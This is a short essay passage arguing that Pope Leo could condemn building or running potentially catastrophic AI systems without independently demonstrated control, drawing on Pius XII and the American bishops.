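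Leo could avoid both problems by condemning a way of acting rather than a kind of machine. He could teach that nobody may build or run a system that might endanger everyone unless they have first shown independent experts that they can control it. Another reader of the Transformer article wanted a similar demand, that no leading model go on sale without independent evaluation, and suggested that a chief executive would much prefer a lecture about data and water to that demand. The evaluation would have to begin well before the sale, given the Hugging Face incident.

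Such a rule would apply Pius XII's concern with control and the American bishops' burden of proof to a new danger, without requiring Leo to say when superintelligence will arrive or whether a machine can think. A flat condemnation is harder to justify at present, because he would have to hold that no safeguard could ever be good enough. That is the kind of technical judgement he has said the Church cannot make.
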